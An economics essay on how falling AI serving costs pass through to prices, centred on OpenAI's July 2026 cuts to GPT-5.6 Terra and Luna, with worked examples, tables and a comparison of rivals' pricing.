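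Most ChatGPT users are on the cheaper plans. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* cites a reported 35 million Plus and Pro subscribers in October 2025, about 4% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. A year later, ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI's July 2026 price cuts differed between Luna, Terra and Sol. Free users benefited in August, when OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for Free and Go users, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI kept separate limits on images and uploaded files, and free users could still use only Luna, the smallest model.

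Advertising can make such a change profitable. If an answer earns 0.1 cents from advertisements and costs 0.15 cents to serve, the developer loses money on every extra answer and has a reason to limit them. If the cost falls to 0.05 cents, each extra answer makes money, so the developer no longer has that reason to limit them.

OpenAI's figures are in roughly this range. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts advertising revenue at a yearly rate of $1 billion in August, or at most about $1 a year for each weekly user. At GPT-5.6 Luna's list prices, an answer with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs a tenth of a cent, so $1 would pay for 1,000 answers, or nearly three a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, unless it sells Luna at a loss. The same answers would cost less than half as much on GPT-6 Luna.

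At list prices, an answer that costs 0.1 cents from GPT-5.6 Luna would cost 3.6 cents from GPT-6.2 Astra. Advertising can therefore pay for plenty of use of a small model long before it can pay for use of a flagship. How much free users gain depends mostly on how quickly developers can fit a flagship's abilities into a model as cheap as Luna.

### Which businesses gain most

A uniform price cut saves the most money for the customers that spend the most. In Ramp's data, 1% of businesses provide about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from business customers. If that 1% spends $80 million and the other 99% spend $20 million, a 10% cut saves the first group $8 million and the second $2 million. Businesses that don't buy AI save nothing directly. They made up about half of Ramp's customers in March 2026, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off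 and up* (2026).

The heaviest users, the top 1%, spent $7,205 per employee in August, 9.7% less than in July. Ramp warns that holidays may explain part of the drop and that later data could change the figures. Flagship models' share of tokens fell from 53% to 45% within weeks but was still higher than at the start of July.

How much customers saved also depended on their supplier. Between 1 August and early September, the effective price fell by 38% at OpenAI, to 48 cents per million tokens, and by 22% at Anthropic, to 90 cents. Both declines reflect price cuts and customers' moves to cheaper models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, quotes Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian as saying that Anthropic "probably has some pricing power" but that its advantage was shrinking.

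Those moves can save far more than a price cut. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) describes software that sends each request to the cheapest model likely to handle it. Small models do about as well as the best ones at sorting text, extracting facts and answering short questions, but fall behind on multi-step reasoning and specialist work. A company that spends $4,000 a month on Astra to write 100 million tokens could move the routine half to Luna for $25, cutting its bill by 49%, to $2,025.

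No price has changed in that case, so the saving isn't pass-through. But once many keen buyers can use a basic model for half of their work, they will pay less for the flagship, as in the example. Companies that can't separate their routine work from the rest, or whose work is nearly all difficult, benefit only from the lower flagship price.

A change in how developers charge could change who gets future savings. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told an investor conference in September that she would like large customers to pay for completed work instead of tokens. If a task uses 200,000 tokens at $10 per million and a better model needs half as many, a customer who pays by the token saves $1 immediately. If the customer instead pays $2 per completed task, the developer keeps that dollar until competition forces the price down. But the developer would also bear the cost of failed attempts,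 which customers now pay.

### Models that few or no customers can buy

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations because it could hack into software. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, these organizations were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software before attackers had similar tools.

The public waited about two months for a model of the same class as Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, with safeguards, to everyone and Mythos 5 to partners, both at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. The wait for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much shorter. 9to5Mac reports that in September it went first to members of OpenAI's cybersecurity programme and was to reach ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users within days.

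Anthropic says it added the safeguards because people could misuse such models to carry out wide-reaching cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Fable 5.2 often redirects requests it detects in these fields to a weaker model. In other fields, the public version seems to perform almost as well as the restricted Mythos 5.2. It scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research, compared with 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The safeguards mainly disadvantage legitimate biologists and security researchers, who can apply for fuller access but otherwise get less from the flagship than other customers.

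Restricted access sometimes costs more. OpenAI charges approved customers $20 per million tokens read and $100 per million written for GPT-6 Cyber, twice Astra's original price. But its restricted model for the life sciences costs the same as Astra originally did.

People who will never use a restricted model can still benefit from it. If a partner uses the model to fix a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses that browser is safer. Token prices don't reflect that benefit. An early public release could have reduced it by giving attackers access to the model at the same time.

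By late 2026 people were also debating whether to keep the strongest models entirely internal. One argument for doing so is the risk of misuse, since customers can't use a withheld model to plan an attack. But withholding a model doesn't prevent harm it might cause while its developer is using it.

How much users lose when a developer withholds a flagship depends on the price they would have paid for it. In the example with rival basic models, the keen buyer gains $9 from buying the flagship at $21, the same as from buying the basic model. If the developer withholds the flagship, the keen buyer therefore loses nothing, while the developer loses $11. If several developers sold flagships at cost, the keen buyer would gain $20, and would lose $11 of that if they all withdrew their flagships. Real buyers are more varied, so some would lose even when prices are high.

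A model kept internal can still make the developer's other products cheaper to run by improving the software that serves them. But rivals can't buy access to the model and use it to look for the same savings, and prices fall less at first when only one developer has a saving. Keeping a model internal for safety could therefore also widen the developer's margin, even if that played no part in the decision.

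### From the developer to the final customer

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a writing assistant or a customer-service system. If serving costs fall by $2 per million tokens and the developer passes on two thirds of the saving, the application company saves $1.33. If that company also passes on two thirds, its customers save 89 cents, or 44% of the original saving. If a third seller in the chain did the same, its customers would receive only 30% of the original saving.

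The cloud marketplaces that bring in much of Anthropic's revenue may not add such a step. CloudPrice lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 on Amazon's marketplace, the same as OpenAI's own price at the time. A second Amazon listing cost 10% more, which matches OpenAI's surcharge for processing data in a particular region. If the marketplace takes a share, it probably comes out of the developer's revenue.

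A percentage fee raises the price but can increase pass-through. Suppose the monopolist in the straight-line example has to pay a marketplace 20% of each sale. Its most profitable price is then $7.50 when serving costs $4 and $6.25 when it costs $2, compared with $7 and $6 without the fee. Buyers receive 63% of the saving instead of 50%.

Application companies matter more, because they set their own prices. In the same example, suppose tokens are an application's only cost.

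| How customers get the model | Price before | Price after | Share of the $2 saving passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly from the developer | $7.00 | $6.00 | 50% |
| Through many competing applications | $7.00 | $6.00 | 50% |
| Through one application with no rivals | $8.50 | $8.00 | 25% |

In the last row, both companies add a monopoly margin. Customers would be better off if the developer sold its own application, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, unless it then made it harder for competing applications to use its model.

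When a saving passes through two sellers, the second can cut its price by more than its own cost falls. Athey and Scott Morton assume that companies using AI charge a fixed percentage above their marginal cost. If that markup is 25%, then when the cost of tokens falls by $1.33, the application's price falls by $1.67, or 83% of the original $2.

Athey and Scott Morton also distinguish a fee for each use of AI from a fixed fee for access. A high usage fee raises the prices that final customers pay, while a high access fee reduces the number of companies that can afford to enter. Suppose customers spend $100 million a year on a type of application, and $20 million of that is left after marginal costs. That would support 20 companies with fixed costs of $1 million each, but only 10 if an access fee raised those costs to $2 million. A developer could cut its token price and recover the money through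 the access fee, which would give customers cheaper applications but fewer to choose from.

Tokens are also only part of the cost of providing an application. If a company spends $6 on tokens for each $30 monthly subscription, halving the token price saves it $3. Passing on two thirds of that would lower the subscription by $2, or about 7%. Companies often prefer round prices, so the customer may still pay $30 and get a better model, a higher usage limit, or no improvement.

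## A worked example: OpenAI's price cuts of July 2026

On 29 July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of its three GPT-5.6 models, had helped make itself cheaper to run. The next day it cut the prices of the two smaller models, Terra and Luna, and told customers it was "passing those gains on". The case is a good test of the whole procedure because OpenAI credited an AI system with the saving, gave figures for part of it, and published its prices before and after the cuts.

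### What GPT-5.6 Sol did

The saving was in serving costs. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) gives figures for two improvements.

One change was to the kernels, the code that runs on the chips. Sol looked for calculations that OpenAI could do in advance, skip or run in parallel, and rewrote the kernels the company used to serve customers. OpenAI reports that this work lowered the total cost of serving by 20%.

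The other was to speculative decoding, a way to write text faster. A large model normally needs a full pass through its calculations for every token it writes. In speculative decoding, a small "draft" model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses before the first wrong one and supplies the next token itself. If the draft model guesses four tokens at a time and each guess has a 70% chance of being right, a pass produces 2.77 tokens on average. At 78%, it produces 3.23, or 17% more.

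Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model. It also monitored the draft model's training and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI says this work improved "token-generation efficiency" by more than 15%.

OpenAI describes other savings without giving figures. Sol helped spread requests more evenly across chips, which "dramatically reduced" serving costs, and helped find better settings for each kind of workload. People led the process, and OpenAI doesn't estimate what its engineers would have achieved without Sol, so the 20% may overstate what automated research added.

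### How far the savings could lower prices

If the same chips write 15% more tokens, each token costs 13% less, because 1/1.15 is 0.87. With the 20% kernel saving as well, the cost falls to 0.80 × 0.87 = 0.70 of its old level, a saving of 30%. That is probably too high, because a better draft model speeds up writing but not reading. If writing accounts for half of the serving cost, the total saving is 25%. The kernel saving and the token gain also both seem to describe Sol, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much cheaper Terra and Luna became to run.

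Prices per million tokens changed very unevenly, according to a user's list in the OpenAI forum thread *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*.

| Model | New text read | Stored text read | Text written | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | $5 | 50 cents | $30 | None |
| Terra | $2.50 to $2 | 25 to 20 cents | $15 to $12 | −20% |
| Luna | $1 to 20 cents | 10 to 2 cents | $6 to $1.20 | −80% |

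A company that used Luna to write 100 million tokens a month saved $480 a month. The same amount of writing cost $300 less on Terra, but the cost on Sol didn't change. Sol's customers instead got a "Fast mode", up to 2.5 times as fast at twice the price, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). Subscription prices didn't change either, but Terra and Luna now used up less of a subscriber's allowance.

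When a seller passes on all of a 20% cost saving, the price falls by 20% only if it was equal to the cost. If Luna had a gross margin of 40%, serving a million written tokens cost $3.60 and sold for $6. A 20% saving would then be 72 cents, or 12% of the price. Even if Luna had no margin and the saving was 30%, passing it all on would have lowered the price only to $4.20.

The next table shows what Luna's actual price cut of $4.80 would imply for different starting costs, assuming a 30% saving.

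| Luna's cost before the saving | Saving | Implied pass-through rate | Gross margin at the new price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $1.80 | 2.7 | −250% |
| $3.60 | $1.08 | 4.4 | −110% |
| $1.50 | $0.45 | 10.7 | 13% |
| $0.75 | $0.23 | 21.3 | 56% |

Pass-through can exceed 1 in theory, but these rates are too high to believe. For example, a monopolist whose customers have a constant elasticity of demand lowers its price by the same percentage as its cost falls, which here would be 30% instead of 80%. Something other than the two measured savings must explain most of Luna's price cut.

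Terra's price cut is easier to explain. Sevilla and colleagues estimated a gross margin of roughly 30% for OpenAI's business while GPT-5 was its leading model. If Terra's margin was 30%, OpenAI spent $10.50 of the $15 price on serving the model. A 30% saving on that cost would be $3.15, and OpenAI cut the price by $3, so the pass-through rate would be 0.95. If the saving was only 20%, or $2.10, the rate would be 1.4.

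Both rates are higher than theory predicts for a market with two to five strong sellers. If OpenAI alone had the $3.15 saving, the price should have fallen by about $0.50 to $1 at first, and by $2.10 to $2.60 once rivals had caught up. So competition or something else probably contributed to Terra's price cut too.

OpenAI did not cut Sol's list price in July, although Sol is the model whose savings it described. On 21 August, it cut Sol's price to $4 and $20. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the new price as a promotion that would last at least until 21 November. Under the same assumptions as for Terra, the saving on a million written tokens was $6.30 and the price cut was $10, so the estimated pass-through rate rose from 0 at the end of July to 1.6 three weeks later.

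### Why Luna's price fell so far

OpenAI attributes the new prices to years of improvements, so it may have passed on several older savings at once. Most of those improvements must have existed on 26 June, when OpenAI announced Luna's original price of $6, so older savings can explain the cut only if OpenAI had been keeping them as margin. If the new price of $1.20 covers Luna's cost after a 30% saving, the cost before that saving was at most $1.71, and the gross margin at the original price was at least 71%.

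Such a wide margin is plausible if OpenAI based Luna's price on its rivals' prices. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, points out that before the cut, Luna cost the same per input token as Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. After the cut, it cost 20% less than Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was priced at $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens. Willison, an independent software developer, moved a demonstration site from Gemini to Luna.

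OpenAI was also considering price cuts well before it announced the savings. On 11 June, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) cited unnamed people saying OpenAI might lower token prices if Anthropic did. Anthropic then launched Claude Opus 5 on 24 July at half the price of Fable 5. Google had also just introduced two cheap models, according to VentureBeat's *AI price wars*.

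The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* suggests that cheap Chinese models and Microsoft's own models probably added to the pressure to cut prices. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reports that cost-conscious customers were switching to Chinese developers. Few customers in the United States seem to have switched, since Ramp found that at most 3.6% of the businesses on its platform used open-source models. OpenAI may still have cut its prices to keep that share low.

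Large price cuts in chips and cloud computing have followed rivals' moves too, as AMD's did in 2006 and Amazon's in 2014.

OpenAI also had reason to want more customers. Its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating margin became more negative (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses*). Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the same period. In September, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that the price cut had helped increase Luna's use roughly tenfold (Hu, 2026, *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*).

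If customers use ten times as many tokens at a fifth of the price, revenue doubles, but profit may not. Suppose serving a million written tokens costs c dollars after the savings. At the old price, OpenAI would earn 6 − c dollars on each million. At the new price, it earns 1.20 − c dollars per million on ten times as many tokens, so gross profit is higher only if c is below 67 cents. This also assumes the price cut caused all of the growth, but Luna was only a few weeks old and its use would have grown anyway. If the price cut caused only a fivefold increase, revenue would have stayed the same and gross profit would have fallen, however little Luna cost to run.

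The savings alone couldn't have provided enough computing power for that growth. A 30% cut in chip time lets the same chips serve 43% more tokens. OpenAI must have moved chips from other work or added new ones, unless Luna had been using only a small part of the chips available to it.

OpenAI may therefore have accepted a lower profit on Luna, or even a loss, to gain customers who might later buy more. Its later prices are weak evidence against a loss. In September, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna at half the price or less and told Franzen that the new prices were permanent. A company already losing money on every token would be less likely to halve its price permanently, though GPT-6 Luna may have cost less to run.

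The differences between the three price changes also fit a strategy of separating the tiers. Before the cut, an output token from Sol cost five times as much as one from Luna, and afterwards it cost 25 times as much. OpenAI could compete for simple, high-volume work without giving a discount to customers who needed its best model. PitchBook had described the market this way. The strategy explains why Luna's price fell more than Sol's, but not why it fell by as much as 80%. The strategy also didn't keep Sol's price up for long.

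The most likely explanation is that Luna started with a wide margin and OpenAI gave up most of it to compete with other cheap models and win customers. The efficiency gains made the price cut less costly, but the two savings with published figures can account for at most 30 percentage points of the 80% cut.

### How rivals responded

Less than two weeks after the July cuts, Anthropic cancelled a plan to raise the prices of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 in September, according to The Stack's *Anthropic follows OpenAI with frontier model price cuts*. Anthropic didn't explain why. Customers avoided a 50% increase, but a price index would show no change.

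On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna within hours of each other. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies said they were passing on efficiency savings. Opus 5.5 cost 20% less per token than Opus 5, and Anthropic claimed that it cost around 40% less to run. If the 40% refers to what a customer pays for the same work, Opus 5.5 must also have used about 25% fewer tokens, assuming a similar mix of input and output tokens.

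Anthropic's announcement came eight weeks after OpenAI's. Anthropic may have copied Sol's methods, or it may already have been working on its own savings. Copying at least some of the methods should be fairly quick, because speculative decoding is widely known and the programming languages Sol used for the kernels are open source.

Some buyers got much larger discounts than the price lists show. Parekh, citing The Information, writes that OpenAI offered the coding company Replit more than 30% off a contract worth over $100 million a year. Replit moved most of its AI spending away from Anthropic after a few hours of code changes and a few days of work on its products. OpenAI also offered DataCamp 40% off if it replaced Anthropic's coding tool with OpenAI's. Because that discount depended on dropping a rival, it was a bid for market share, whether or not OpenAI's serving costs had fallen.

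### What happened to the effective price

In Ramp's data, the effective price per million tokens fell between 1 August and early September by 38% at OpenAI, from about $0.77 to $0.48, and by 22% at Anthropic, from about $1.15 to $0.90.

Starting the comparison in August makes the later price falls look more significant, because both companies' prices had recently risen. Roytburg reports that OpenAI's effective price jumped in July when Sol came out, and that Anthropic's had not dropped below about 90 cents since June. Anthropic's 22% fall therefore mostly reversed an earlier rise. The period also begins two days after OpenAI's July cuts, so it may miss part of their immediate effect.

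The July cuts alone might have changed OpenAI's average price very little. Suppose Sol accounted for 60% of tokens at an average price of $1.00 per million, Terra for 30% at 50 cents, and Luna for 10% at 20 cents.

| Step | OpenAI's average price |
|---|---|
| Before the cuts | 77 cents |
| July cuts to Terra and Luna, same use of each model | 72 cents |
| August cut to Sol, assumed to save its users 25% | 57 cents |
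| 13% of all tokens move from Sol to Luna | 48 cents |

These shares are invented, but they show how an 80% cut to a cheap model can lower the average price by only a few cents. In this example, most of the fall comes from the later cut to Sol and from customers who switched models.

OpenAI's own measure of quality-adjusted prices shows a much steeper fall. OpenAI claims that Luna, at its new price, matched the leading models of a year earlier at about 6% of their cost per task. At Luna's original price, the figure would have been about 30%, so customers who needed only last year's quality could have saved about 70% before the July cuts by switching to Luna.

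### Where the money went

In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar describes the price cuts as part of a cycle in which lower costs lead more people to use AI, the added use brings in revenue to invest in research and infrastructure, and that investment lowers costs again. In this account, customers receive the saving first, and the extra sales provide the money to reinvest.

OpenAI's revenue grew at first, reaching $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted losses also widened (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). The growth can't all be due to the price cuts, because GPT-5.6 itself was new. Enterprise revenue rose 32% from June to July, almost entirely before the cuts, according to Friar's figures.

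Growth then stopped for a time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below OpenAI's projections. If lower prices increased use in those months, revenue didn't rise as a result, so OpenAI had no extra money from it to reinvest. Two months is too short to show whether the cycle works in the long run.

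Chip suppliers could also take some of the saving later. If serving costs were entirely chip rent at market prices, the autumn's 48% rise in B200 rents would more than cancel a 30% cut in chip time.

### The figures that would settle it

OpenAI could resolve most of the uncertainty by publishing a few more numbers.

| Undisclosed figure | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Serving cost per million tokens for each model, before and after | The true saving, and whether Luna's new price covers its cost |
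| Which models the 20% and 15% gains apply to, and whether they overlap | Whether the measured saving is closer to 20% or 30% |
| Savings from load balancing and better settings | How much the two published figures leave out |
| When each improvement came into use | Whether the saving came before or after OpenAI set the launch prices |
| Tokens sold and average price paid for each model | What customers saved after discounts, and how much more they used |
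| What engineers would have achieved without Sol | How much of the saving came from automated research |

The first row matters most. Suppose the cost of serving a million Luna output tokens fell from 90 cents at launch to 50 cents by 30 July. Passing on the full 40-cent saving would have lowered the price from $6 to $5.60. The other $4.40 of the price cut would have come out of OpenAI's margin.
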